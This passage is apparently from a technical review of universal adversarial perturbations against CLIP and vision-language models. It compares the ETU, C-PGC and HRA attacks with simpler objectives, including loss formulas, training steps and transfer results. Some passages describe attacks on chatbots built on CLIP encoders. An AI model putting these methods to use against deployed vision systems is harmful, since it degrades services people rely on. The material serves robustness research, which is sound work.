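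CLIP's zero-shot rule has flat boundaries in embedding space, and *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* makes direct use of them. When $z$ also has length 1, the distance from an image to the boundary between its own text $y$ and a wrong text $k$ is

$$\frac{z\cdot(w_y-w_k)}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}$$

The attack goes through the training images and updates one shared perturbation to push each image across the boundaries between the correct text and several incorrect ones at once. Finding the nearest boundaries exactly would take too many gradient computations, so the algorithm uses the incorrect texts that are most similar to the image.

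Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) gave a formal reason why flat boundaries are vulnerable. Suppose the smallest label-changing perturbation for each image has length 1, and these perturbations all lie in a space of $m$ dimensions. Then there is a direction in which a step of length proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, either forwards or backwards, changes the label of most images. Random noise needs a length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A linear classifier with $K$ classes has $m=K-1$. For ten classes and a 224 by 224 image, $\sqrt{m}$ is 3 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

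This result applies directly to a classifier that is linear in the pixels. CLIP is linear only in the embedding, and its image encoder makes the class boundaries curved in pixel space, where the attacker works. For ordinary deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, so flat boundaries don't fully explain such small universal perturbations. They therefore added curvature to their analysis. If the boundaries around many images curve towards those images along the same directions, a step in one of these directions crosses them sooner than it would cross flat boundaries. They proved that enough shared curvature guarantees a small universal perturbation, and they found directions of shared curvature in deep networks.

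Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, followed these curved directions further and found something close to a common shift. They moved images along one direction at a time and recorded the score of a chosen class. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one direction, which looks like faint diamond striping, raised the "frog" score for almost any image, so that a striped deer became a frog. The score was approximately the sum of two parts:

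$$F_c(x)\approx G(a)+H(x_\perp)$$

Here $a$ is the amount of striping in the image, and $x_\perp$ is everything else in the image. Adding more striping changes only $G$, so the effect on the score hardly depends on what the picture shows. Jetley and colleagues also found that the network uses these directions to classify ordinary images. On this account, universal perturbations work through the features that make the classifier accurate.

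This result differs from the common-shift model in the effect of reversing the perturbation's sign. The frog score was roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the striping raised it, as adding it did. Under a common shift, replacing $\delta$ with $-\delta$ would roughly reverse $v$, and the most favoured class would become the least favoured. Testing both versions on CLIP would take little compute and would help show which account fits better.

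### The pattern as the dominant feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that the network treats a universal perturbation as the content and the image as noise, although people usually think of the perturbation as the noise.

They fed a classifier the image alone, the pattern alone and the two together, and compared the full lists of class scores. They measured agreement between two lists by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. To test this measure, they added together pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the classifier VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, that photograph's scores also had the higher correlation with the sum's scores.

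They then tested a photograph with a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 classify images as sea lions. The scores for the perturbed photograph followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the original photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the scores, but less strongly. With per-image perturbations, the scores stayed closer to those for the original photograph even though the label changed, and the perturbation had little meaning by itself.

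If images are only background noise, the choice of training images should matter little. Zhang and colleagues made targeted perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated collections of photographs. Averaged over eight target classes, GoogLeNet classified between 58.9% and 60.0% of test images as the target class, depending on the collection. But plain white images and random noise produced less effective perturbations, so real photographs must provide something that these don't.

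If the perturbation's pattern completely dominated the photograph, all the perturbed embeddings would end up close together, whereas a common shift would move them all but preserve the differences between them. CLIP's near-total collapse on CIFAR-100 is compatible with both explanations. On ImageNet, the spread of labels suggests that the photograph still matters. This is consistent with the weaker dominance that Zhang and colleagues found for untargeted perturbations.

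### Evidence from inside CLIP

A common shift is more plausible if the encoder responds similarly to the pattern in different images. For a small enough $\delta$, calculus gives

$$f_I(x+\delta)-f_I(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how fast each embedding value changes with each pixel value. Weng and colleagues describe an early attack that applies this approximation to a network's hidden layers and searches for the $\delta$ that changes them most. The Jacobian depends on the image. The shift is common to two images only if their Jacobians send $\delta$ in nearly the same direction, and at a budget of 12/255 the approximation itself may be poor.

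An attacker can also build a shared direction into the loss. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* takes the difference between the perturbed and clean image embeddings, and the difference between the embeddings of a target text and a source text. It compares the directions of these two differences rather than the embeddings themselves. If the optimisation succeeds, the image embeddings all move in a similar direction because the loss rewards it. Huang and colleagues' untargeted loss does not reward a shared direction, so one would have to emerge on its own.

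In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured shifts in CLIP's embeddings directly, but the attacks they studied perturbed each image separately and targeted four other classifiers. The attacked images still gathered in one region of the embedding space, and the distance between the centres of the clean and attacked groups grew with the attack's budget.

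This movement was consistent enough to serve as a rough detector of attacked images. Krakover and colleagues scored each image by its distance from the point towards which attacked images moved. For a simple one-step gradient attack, the score ranked a random attacked image above a random clean one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two attacks designed to find the smallest possible change, the figure was about 66%. A single fixed pattern might be expected to move embeddings more uniformly than thousands of different ones, but these measurements don't test that or show how much of each image's movement was common to all the images.

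*Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) suggests where in the encoder the damage starts. Kim and colleagues attacked chatbots that receive images through encoders of the CLIP family. Each layer of a Vision Transformer passes information between tiles of the image in the form of "value vectors". Kim and colleagues optimised separate universal perturbations to disrupt different parts of the encoder, then counted how often the chatbots failed at classification.

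For LLaVA-1.5, Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation aimed at the value vectors in the middle layers succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the early layers and 36.2% for the late ones. Aiming at the value vectors in every layer succeeded only 21.8% of the time. They think the middle layers are vulnerable because they combine information from across the image, so a disturbance there changes the meaning passed to later layers. Since they measured LLaVA's output, their results don't show whether different images' embeddings moved in the same direction.

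### What CLIP perturbations look like

Untargeted perturbations for ordinary classifiers generally look like abstract texture, while targeted ones often contain traces of their target. Zhang and colleagues, for example, saw shapes like sea lions in theirs. Surprisingly, many of the untargeted CLIP perturbations that Huang and colleagues made show building-like shapes mixed with marks that resemble nonsensical text. These features become clearer when more surrogate encoders contribute to the pattern, and clearer patterns tend to be more effective.

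CLIP doesn't seem to classify the shapes as people would. Of the most frequent labels in the table, only "cheese factory" might count as an ordinary building. The text-like marks may have a more recognisable effect. When Huang and colleagues showed perturbed landscapes to chatbots built on CLIP encoders, several described the images as book or album covers. "Dust jacket" was also the second most frequent ImageNet label.

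To find out where the shapes come from, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with four CLIP encoders that others had fine-tuned on remote-sensing images, such as aerial views. The resulting patterns resembled remote-sensing pictures whether the team optimised them on remote-sensing images or on ImageNet, which suggests that the shapes come from the encoders and not from the attacker's images.

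Huang and colleagues guess from this that the building-like shapes reflect the web pictures on which most CLIP encoders were trained, and that such shapes are especially good at misleading those encoders. They present this as speculation, partly because the makers of the large web datasets haven't described in detail what the images show. The remote-sensing experiment supports a link between training data and the perturbation's appearance, but it rests on four related encoders and a visual judgement of the results. It also doesn't explain why buildings appear more often than faces, animals or anything else that is common on the web. Huang and colleagues also suggest a connection with CLIP's ability to blend concepts, but they don't test it.

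## Do CLIP-specific losses and generators beat the simple objective?

The simple objective moves each image away from its clean embedding and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. Several teams have designed more elaborate attacks, using captions, mixed images or a separate network that generates the pattern, and they report large gains over simpler losses. Most of their evidence comes from image-text retrieval. When Huang and colleagues compared some of these attacks on zero-shot classification, the best outperformed the simple objective by only 3.2 points, and that lead is doubtful.

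### ETU: cropped patterns and mixed images

Zhang and colleagues compared losses with and without captions as a step towards a fuller attack, ETU (Effective and Transferable Universal Adversarial Attack). They were worried about overfitting. A pattern optimised for many steps on one surrogate encoder may come to depend on that encoder's peculiarities and then fail on others. ETU adds two kinds of variety to the training. For each batch, the attacker

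1. adds the whole pattern to each image and measures how far the embedding has moved from the clean image's embedding and from the caption's;
2. cuts a random region out of the pattern, enlarges it to the size of the image, adds that instead, and measures the same two distances;
3. does this again with the enlarged region on a mixed version of the image;
4. changes the pattern to increase the sum of all these distances.

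Let $D(z)$ be the sum of the two distances for an altered image $z$, and let $c(\delta)$ be the cropped and enlarged pattern. The attacker maximises

$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(x+\delta)+D\big(x+c(\delta)\big)+D\big(\tilde{x}+c(\delta)\big)+\ell\big(f_I(\tilde{x}+c(\delta)),\,p\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the mixed image and $p$ is a blend of clean embeddings used as its reference point. The distance $\ell$ is the KL divergence, which is normally used to compare probability distributions.

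Zhang and colleagues' mixing method, ScMix, takes two random crops of the same photograph, enlarges them and blends them in random proportions. It then blends the result with a different photograph from the batch, which makes up 20% of the final picture. If the first blend is 60% one crop and 40% the other, the final picture is 48% the first crop, 32% the second and 20% the unrelated photograph. The picture looks quite different from the original but still mostly shows the same thing, so the caption still fits.

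The cropping step is meant to make every part of the pattern harmful by itself. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that patterns transfer better when their regions depend less on one another.

The ETU tests checked whether the top-ranked caption for each image was still a correct one. The table gives attack success rates on MSCOCO for patterns made from Flickr30K images on CLIP's ViT-B/16.

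| Victim encoder | Clean-embedding loss | ETU |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the surrogate) | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.9% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 50.3% | 72.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 40.8% | 45.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 35.2% | 43.5% |

ETU did slightly worse on the surrogate and better on every other encoder, as expected from a method that reduces overfitting. The gains were about 20 points against the ResNets but much smaller against the Vision Transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ETU raised the success rate against ResNet-101 from 32.3% to 61.3% but left it at 31.6% against ViT-B/32.

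Zhang and colleagues used each dataset's test images for both training and testing, so their Flickr30K results include images on which they had optimised the pattern. The MSCOCO figures above do not have this problem.

### C-PGC: a generator and a reversed contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues changed both the loss and the thing the attacker optimises. In C-PGC (Contrastive-training Perturbation Generator with Cross-modal conditions), the attacker doesn't adjust the pattern's pixel values directly but trains the generator to turn a fixed block of random noise into a pattern. Fang and colleagues chose this approach because an older generator-based attack had beaten direct optimisation in their preliminary tests. Training repeats these steps:

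1. Draw an image and its captions. Give the generator the noise and the average embedding of the captions, and clip its output to the budget.
2. Add the resulting pattern to the image, and make copies at five different scales with some random noise.
3. Draw a batch of captions belonging to other images, and keep the set whose embeddings lie farthest from the clean image.
4. Compute the loss and update the generator's weights.

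The main part of the loss reverses CLIP's own training: Fang and colleagues treat the true captions as the wrong ones and the farthest captions as the right ones. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\log\frac{S_{\text{true}}}{S_{\text{true}}+S_{\text{far}}},\qquad S=\sum \exp\big(\cos(f_I(x+\delta),f_T(t))/\tau\big)$$

where each $S$ adds up the terms for one set of captions and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose there is one caption of each kind, and the clean image has a similarity of 0.27 to the true caption and 0.10 to the far one (invented figures). The fraction is then 85%. If the pattern changes the similarities to 0.12 and 0.16, the fraction falls to 40%.

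A second term in C-PGC's loss, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the Euclidean distance between the perturbed and clean embeddings. This term is close to the simple objective.

During training, the generator can produce a slightly different pattern for each caption. The published pseudocode returns the pattern from the last step, and the attacker then applies it to every image. A similar generator produces the replacement word for the text side of the attack.

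Fang and colleagues report that C-PGC beat ETU by an average of 17.76 points against unseen models in retrieval on Flickr30K. They also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using ALBEF as the surrogate. ALBEF is an image-text model that also has a network for combining the two kinds of input, and TCL is a similar model. The figures are success rates for finding the right caption.

| Version | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP, Vision Transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
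|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-PGC | 90.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
| No contrastive loss | 76.5% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| No distance term | 79.5% | 56.5% | 39.8% | 52.2% |
| Random captions instead of the farthest | 61.9% | 43.7% | 40.3% | 54.2% |
| No caption input to the generator | 85.2% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 47.2% |

The contrastive loss made a large difference against TCL and a moderate one against the convolutional CLIP, but it added only 0.1 points against CLIP's Vision Transformer. Choosing the farthest captions made a large difference on the surrogate but almost none against the convolutional CLIP.

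These figures need some caution. In a second comparison of losses, Fang and colleagues report the same results for the contrastive loss alone, on four of the six victim models, as those listed here for the distance term alone, so at least one set must be mislabelled. The second comparison also includes a squared-distance loss that succeeded only 12.0% of the time on ALBEF, its own surrogate, but 37.3% of the time against CLIP's Vision Transformer. A pattern that weak is unlikely to have caused most of the failures on CLIP, and the replaced word is the more likely cause.

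### Two attempts at better optimisation

Training a generator takes a long time. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) returned to optimising the pattern directly in *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They report that their method, DO-UAP, took a twenty-third of the time and attacked more effectively in tests on three datasets, six models and three tasks. If so, C-PGC's effectiveness doesn't come from using a generator. Huang and colleagues describe DO-UAP as an efficient version of C-PGC but didn't include it in their comparison.

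The three researchers who designed ETU took a different route with their later attack, HRA (Hierarchical Refinement Attack), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. HRA keeps the two basic distances, from the clean image and from the caption, and also uses ScMix. It changes the update step. Ordinary momentum adds some of the previous gradient to the current one, so that the pattern doesn't change direction with every batch. HRA also looks ahead: the algorithm takes a few provisional steps, averages the gradients it finds there, and uses them to correct the current step:

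$$\tilde{g}=g+0.9\,g_{\text{past}}+0.1\,g_{\text{future}}$$

The paper's pseudocode subtracts the last term instead of adding it. Looking two steps ahead raised training time from 229 to 553 seconds on one GPU.

The look-ahead helped, but ordinary momentum provided much of the benefit. Against ViT-L/14, HRA's attack success rate on caption retrieval was 39.3% without momentum, 59.8% with ordinary momentum and 61.8% with the look-ahead. Against ResNet-101, the rates were 66.7%, 70.9% and 77.4%.

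HRA also chooses its replacement word differently from C-PGC. It masks each word in the training captions to find which ones affect the embedding most, tries those words in other sentences, and keeps the ones that do the most damage overall.

### How much of the gain comes from the word

The replaced word doesn't help against a zero-shot classifier, so it matters how much the image pattern contributed to the retrieval results.

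HRA's designers measured the two parts separately on Flickr30K, with patterns made on ViT-B/16:

| Victim | Image pattern alone | Word alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 40.5% | 76.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 28.3% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 36.8% | 32.0% | 61.8% |
| TCL | 24.3% | 35.3% | 52.4% |

Replacing one word did more harm than the image pattern against two of these four victim models. HRA's image pattern still beat ETU, which changes only the image. In the same paper, ETU scored 56.8% against ResNet-50, 22.6% against ViT-B/32 and 20.9% against ViT-L/14.

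There is no such breakdown for C-PGC, but image captioning provides a check, because the model receives only a picture and a replaced word can't play any part. The HRA paper made patterns on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested them on BLIP, a captioning model. On a measure of agreement with human captions, BLIP scored 131.4 on clean images, 117.3 with C-PGC's pattern, 114.8 with ETU's and 106.6 with HRA's. C-PGC did slightly less damage than ETU, although it had been far ahead in retrieval. Much of that advantage probably came from the replaced word.

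More recent attacks have continued to move towards text. *MADA-Attack*, for instance, criticizes existing universal attacks for working mainly on images and overlooking the text and its interaction with the image. Taking text into account may strengthen attacks on retrieval systems, but it is less relevant to a classifier whose text the attacker can't change.

Even with the word removed, retrieval isn't a close substitute for classification. A correct caption competes with many others, some of which may describe very similar scenes, so a small change in the image embedding can push it out of first place. ETU made ViT-L/14 rank a wrong caption first in 43.5% of the MSCOCO cases it had previously got right, but the success rate was only 22.8% when the attack had to push every correct caption out of the top ten. A class list usually has fewer and more distinct options. The ETU, C-PGC and HRA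 papers report results for retrieval, captioning and similar tasks, but none for zero-shot classification.

### The comparison on zero-shot classification

Huang and colleagues ran the missing test in their study of many-encoder attacks. They tested the image patterns on the same eight datasets and nine victim encoders as the simple objective, and again measured the relative accuracy loss. They used the original teams' patterns or official code, and one of ETU's designers supplied its patterns, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the results.

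They also included Meta-UAP, which Weng's team designed for ordinary image classifiers. Its pattern came from three ImageNet classifiers (DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), without CLIP or captions. The table gives the best version of each attack.

| Dataset | C-PGC | ETU | Meta-UAP | Simple objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 70.2% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.9% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 88.3% |
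| GTSRB | 70.2% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Food101 | 51.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | 40.4% | 34.1% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| SUN397 | 37.9% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 38.1% | 31.1% | 28.5% | 26.3% |
| STL-10 | 28.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Mean | 51.6% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 48.4% |

The means differ by at most 3.2 points, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the CLIP-specific attacks have no significant advantage over those designed for image classifiers. They don't estimate how much each mean varies between training runs, so repeating the training could easily change the order of the four.

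However, C-PGC's rank depended on the dataset, which the overall means don't show. It came last on the two CIFAR datasets and the traffic signs, but first on the other five. Its mean over those five was 39.2%, compared with 34.2% for ETU, 31.9% for Meta-UAP and 30.8% for the simple objective. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary photographs might therefore conclude that C-PGC is a real improvement.

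The choice of victims makes this less certain. Huang and colleagues describe the nine victims as black-box, but the best versions of C-PGC and ETU both came from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which is one of the nine. They leave this encoder out for these two attacks when they plot the results for each victim, but they don't mention leaving it out of the averages.

If the averages include the surrogate, they overstate how well both attacks transfer to other models. If each attack caused a 90% loss on the surrogate, the mean over the other eight victims would be 46.8% for C-PGC and 44.8% for ETU, both below the simple objective's 48.4%. C-PGC would lose its overall lead if its loss on the surrogate was above about 77%, assuming the simple objective does about as well on ViT-B/16 as on the other victims. That is plausible, since C-PGC's retrieval success rate on this encoder is 89% or more. The same correction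 could remove most of C-PGC's lead on the five photographic datasets, since even a 100% loss on the surrogate would leave a mean of about 32% on the other victims.

The difference in training data favours the simple objective, but probably only slightly. Huang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, while C-PGC and ETU used captioned photographs from Flickr30K or MSCOCO. C-PGC's mean was 51.6% with Flickr30K and 50.0% with MSCOCO, and the 16-encoder version of the simple objective did 3.8 points worse with MSCOCO than with ImageNet. A similar drop would put the single-encoder version at around 45%, which would roughly cancel the correction for C-PGC's surrogate. The amount of training was similar, since C-PGC's usual 40 passes through 30,000 images make 1.2 million image presentations, about the same as one pass through ImageNet.

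The classification test is fair to C-PGC's image pattern, even though C-PGC was also designed to change a word in the text. Fang and colleagues optimise the pattern and the word separately, and list the lack of interaction between them as a limitation, so leaving out the word should not weaken the pattern.

### Why the retrieval gains don't carry over

Zhang and colleagues found that ETU clearly beat the simple clean-embedding objective on unseen encoders. Huang and colleagues also measured retrieval on MSCOCO, using images as queries, and found a relative drop of 42.3% for the simple objective, 40.2% for ETU and 43.8% for C-PGC. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues trained the simple objective with KL divergence and batches of 16 images, while Huang and colleagues used cosine similarity and batches of 1,024. Some of what ETU adds may compensate for the less steady gradients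 of small batches. The most direct test would be to compare the losses with the same surrogate, images and batch size, but nobody seems to have done this.

The surrogate encoder had a much larger effect than the attack method. C-PGC's mean fell from 51.6% to 24.3% when its pattern came from CLIP's ResNet-101 instead of ViT-B/16, and ETU's fell from 49.8% to 25.2% with a ResNet surrogate. Both ResNet results are worse than those for patterns made from ordinary classifiers. TRM-UAP, which needs no real training images, reached 42.0% using only a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

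This last result is surprising because GoogLeNet wasn't trained to match images with text. The GoogLeNet pattern presumably disturbs visual features that many networks use, whatever their training task. Meta-UAP's pattern may do this better because it had to fool three different classifiers at once, but this also makes Meta-UAP an imperfect comparison for attacks that used a single CLIP encoder.

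Huang and colleagues tested four chatbots built around CLIP-type encoders on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, and the simple objective reduced performance the most. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the relative loss was 20.1% for the simple objective, 16.7% for ETU, 15.7% for C-PGC and 14.4% for Meta-UAP, even though the figures for the last three use each method's best version for every combination.

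The simple objective also gained far more from additional surrogates than ETU's loss function did. When Huang and colleagues drew on a pool of 16 encoders during training, the simple objective's mean loss in zero-shot classification rose from 48.4% to 69.2%. The same procedure with ETU's loss function reached only 48.2%, slightly less than ETU's original pattern had achieved with one encoder. They attribute this to the simple objective's generic design, since it depends only on image embeddings and so applies to any kind of encoder. However, they tested no other CLIP-specific loss function this way, and C-PGC's contrastive one might gain more from a larger pool. ETU's single-encoder figure may also include results on the encoder used to train its pattern.

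## Does the same perturbation work on other datasets, class lists and prompts?

A universal perturbation computed on one collection of photographs can greatly reduce accuracy on very different ones. The strongest L∞ pattern that Huang and colleagues made from ImageNet photographs removed between 57% and 98% of CLIP's accuracy on eight datasets, including images of traffic signs, dishes and car models. It is harder to say why the loss varies so much, because a new dataset changes several things at once.

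### What a new dataset changes

The operator may use different images, class names or prompt templates from those the attacker expected. Changing the class names or template changes only the text embeddings, so a perturbed image's embedding stays the same. The perturbation may move the embeddings of new images more or less than it moved those of the attacker's images.

To measure the effect of changing the images, the class names or the prompt templates, an experimenter has to hold the other two fixed. A test on a new dataset changes the images and names together, and it can change the templates too. In their targeted tests, for example, Huang and colleagues used the templates that Radford and colleagues had supplied for each dataset. A high loss on traffic signs could therefore come from the images, the names or the templates.

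### Eight datasets and the limit set by chance

Huang and colleagues computed their strongest L∞ pattern on 64 surrogate encoders, with a budget of 12/255, and tested it on nine others. Its mean relative accuracy loss over the eight datasets was 75.6%. The raw losses aren't quite comparable, because a classifier that gives every image the same label keeps an accuracy of $1/K$ on $K$ equally common classes. With a clean accuracy of $a$, the loss in that case is

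$$1-\frac{1}{K a}$$

An attack can exceed this ceiling only by pushing accuracy below chance. Huang and colleagues don't list clean accuracies, so the ceilings below use illustrative round figures.

| Dataset | Classes | Relative accuracy loss | Assumed clean accuracy | Ceiling | Loss as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 97.8% | 70% | 98.6% | 99% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 89.4% | 50% | 95.3% | 94% |
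| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.6% | 90% | 88.9% | 99% |
| Food101 | 101 | 80.1% | 90% | 98.9% | 81% |
| SUN397 | 397 | 65.0% | 70% | 99.6% | 65% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 64.6% | 80% | 99.4% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 63.4% | 70% | 99.9% | 63% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 57.1% | 97% | 89.7% | 64% |

The assumed clean accuracies make little difference to the ceiling in most rows. ImageNet's ceiling is at least 99.8% for any clean accuracy above 50%, and STL-10's rises only from 88.9% to 89.9% as clean accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. GTSRB's ceiling is the least certain, because CLIP is poor at classifying traffic signs and some signs are more common than others.

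The perturbation lowers accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets almost as far as possible, so they are of little use for comparing strong attacks. At 90% clean accuracy, a relative loss of 87.6% leaves CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 11%, one point above chance. A weaker version of the attack, with 16 surrogates, already caused a loss of 86.6% on CIFAR-10, but only 56.0% on ImageNet.

STL-10 has the lowest loss of the eight datasets, but as a share of its ceiling, its loss is about the same as those of ImageNet, Stanford Cars and SUN397. These four datasets have between 10 and 1,000 classes, so STL-10's low loss may not mean that a short list of everyday categories protects the classifier.

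How datasets rank by vulnerability depends very little on the attack. Huang and colleagues' main comparison includes 18 patterns, some made from ordinary classifiers and some from CLIP encoders, using several surrogate datasets. All 18 had their smallest effect on STL-10 and their largest on either CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. Something about these datasets' images or class lists must make CLIP easier or harder to mislead.

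### Are small pictures easier to attack?

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. The tenth is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10. The pattern reaches 99% of the ceiling on one dataset and 64% on the other. Because the class names are nearly identical, most of this difference probably comes from the images.

The most obvious difference is image size, since CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10 images are 96. Both must be enlarged for an encoder that takes images 224 pixels wide, and each CIFAR-10 pixel then covers a 7-by-7 block. Huang and colleagues made all their patterns at 224 by 224 pixels, so they presumably added them after enlarging the images. An enlarged CIFAR-10 image contains almost no fine detail, so nearly all the fine detail that reaches the encoder would come from the pattern. In a full-size photograph, the pattern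 would be mixed with fine detail from the scene itself, such as fur, leaves and brickwork.

CLIP's lead for the correct class over the others, its margin, is probably smaller on blurry pictures, and this may also play a part. To test how much image size matters, someone could shrink the STL-10 pictures to 32 pixels, enlarge them again, and add the same pattern without changing the class list. If the loss rose to about 88%, image size would account for the gap. Recording the margins on the clean pictures would help to separate the two explanations.

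The experiments in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* suggest that missing detail is not the full explanation. The paper's attack uses a CLIP encoder to make a targeted universal perturbation, mostly against ordinary classifiers. For the CIFAR datasets, the patterns were made at 32 by 32 pixels, so they contained no finer detail than the pictures. On average, 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 94.5% of CIFAR-100 images still received the attacker's chosen label. For Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs with about as many classes as CIFAR-100, the best result on any victim model was 92.1%. However, the gap is small, and with a budget of 32/255 these patterns are much stronger than Huang and colleagues'.

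Image size doesn't fully explain which datasets lose the most accuracy either. GTSRB fits the pattern of small images being easier to attack, since many of its pictures are small crops of distant signs. But Food101 photographs are large, and accuracy on them still falls by 81% of the most it could. STL-10 pictures are smaller than ImageNet's but no easier to attack. Low resolution is probably the main reason for the extreme CIFAR results, but other features of the images or class lists must matter on the other datasets.

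### Changing the attacker's images

Another experiment changes the images used to compute the perturbation but keeps the test fixed. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO in their 16-encoder attack, the mean loss fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%, but the change varied between test datasets.

| Test dataset | Pattern from ImageNet | Pattern from MSCOCO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
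| SUN397 | 50.7% | 49.9% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 96.2% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 84.9% | 1.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.1% | 49.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 56.0% | 53.1% | 2.9 |
| Food101 | 74.8% | 69.7% | 5.1 |
| GTSRB | 89.3% | 82.4% | 6.9 |
| STL-10 | 46.8% | 37.3% | 9.5 |

Neither pattern gained an advantage from being tested on the kind of image used to make it. The ImageNet pattern led the MSCOCO pattern by only 2.9 points on ImageNet, less than its average lead, and by much more on traffic signs. When Huang and colleagues tested how well the encoders found the right captions for MSCOCO images, the ImageNet pattern still did slightly more damage (63.7% against 61.9%).

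The MSCOCO pattern may have been weaker partly because it was trained for fewer updates. Huang and colleagues report training every perturbation for one pass through the surrogate dataset, and MSCOCO has roughly a tenth as many images as ImageNet, so its pattern would have had about a tenth as many updates. If shorter training explains part of the 3.8-point difference, the content of the images matters even less than the averages suggest.

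*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* goes further in separating the attacker's images from the victim's. It attacks ImageNet classifiers using images from ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet, after removing every class the two share. The attacker knew the victims' class names but had no pictures of those classes. The pattern still made the victims label 67.1% of test images as hens, the chosen target. Because the attacker already knew the names, this result comes close to isolating the effect of new images. It supports the same conclusion as the MSCOCO experiment, though for a different kind of victim and a larger budget.

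### New class lists

Huang and colleagues' untargeted patterns aren't tied to any class list, because the clean-embedding loss contains no text. If a pattern moves a beagle photo's embedding far enough from all descriptions of a beagle, CLIP will probably mislabel the photo on any list where "beagle" or "dog" is the right answer, though the loss can't guarantee this.

In the simplified model where the pattern adds the same vector $v$ to every image embedding $z$, class $k$ beats the correct class $y$ when $v\cdot(w_k-w_y)$ exceeds the correct class's lead. Dividing both sides by the distance between the two text embeddings gives

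$$v\cdot\frac{w_k-w_y}{\|w_k-w_y\|_2}\;>\;\frac{z\cdot(w_y-w_k)}{\|w_k-w_y\|_2},\qquad \|w_k-w_y\|_2=\sqrt{2-2\,w_k\cdot w_y}$$

The left-hand side is how far the shift moves the image towards class $k$, and the right-hand side is the image's distance from the boundary.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a beagle photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to *dog* and 0.16 to *truck*, and that the two texts have a similarity of 0.80. The texts are 0.63 apart, so the photograph is 0.11/0.63, or about 0.17, from the boundary between them. Now suppose that on a list of dog breeds, *beagle* leads *basset hound* by only 0.02, and those two texts have a similarity of 0.92. The photograph is then 0.02/0.40, or 0.05, from the boundary. The shift therefore has to move the photograph about three and a half times as far to produce "truck" as to produce "basset hound".

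A list of well-separated classes should therefore resist an attack when the images lie far from the boundaries between classes, but much less so if the shift is long or happens to point towards a listed class.

Adding class names to the list can lower the accuracy under attack but never raise it, provided each image's correct class is already on the list and the new names don't correctly describe any of the images. This is because an added wrong class can turn a correct label into an incorrect one but not the reverse. The longer list can also lower the clean accuracy, so the relative loss in accuracy may go up or down.

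The dataset results only partly support the idea that class lists resist better when their classes are well separated. Huang and colleagues' single-encoder pattern reached 21% of the ceiling on STL-10, compared with 31% on ImageNet, but the strongest pattern reached the same percentage on both datasets. We would expect this if the wide gaps between STL-10's classes helped against a short shift but not a long one. On CIFAR-10, where the images are easier to attack, almost the same class names as STL-10's gave no protection.

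Stanford Cars fits this explanation less well. Its class names give the make, model and year, such as "Bentley Arnage Sedan 2009", so many of the texts are very similar. If only closeness mattered, this list should be among the easiest to attack, but its loss is about the same as that of the scenes in SUN397, possibly because the pattern moves images mostly in directions that don't distinguish one car from another. For instance, a shift that makes every photograph look more like a book cover might have little effect on which car model ranks first.

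An experimenter could isolate the effect of the class list by classifying the embeddings of the same perturbed images against different lists, with the prompt template fixed. For ImageNet's dog photographs, one list could contain the correct breed and nine similar breeds, and another the correct breed and nine unrelated objects. The published comparisons between datasets can't isolate this effect because they change both the images and the class names.

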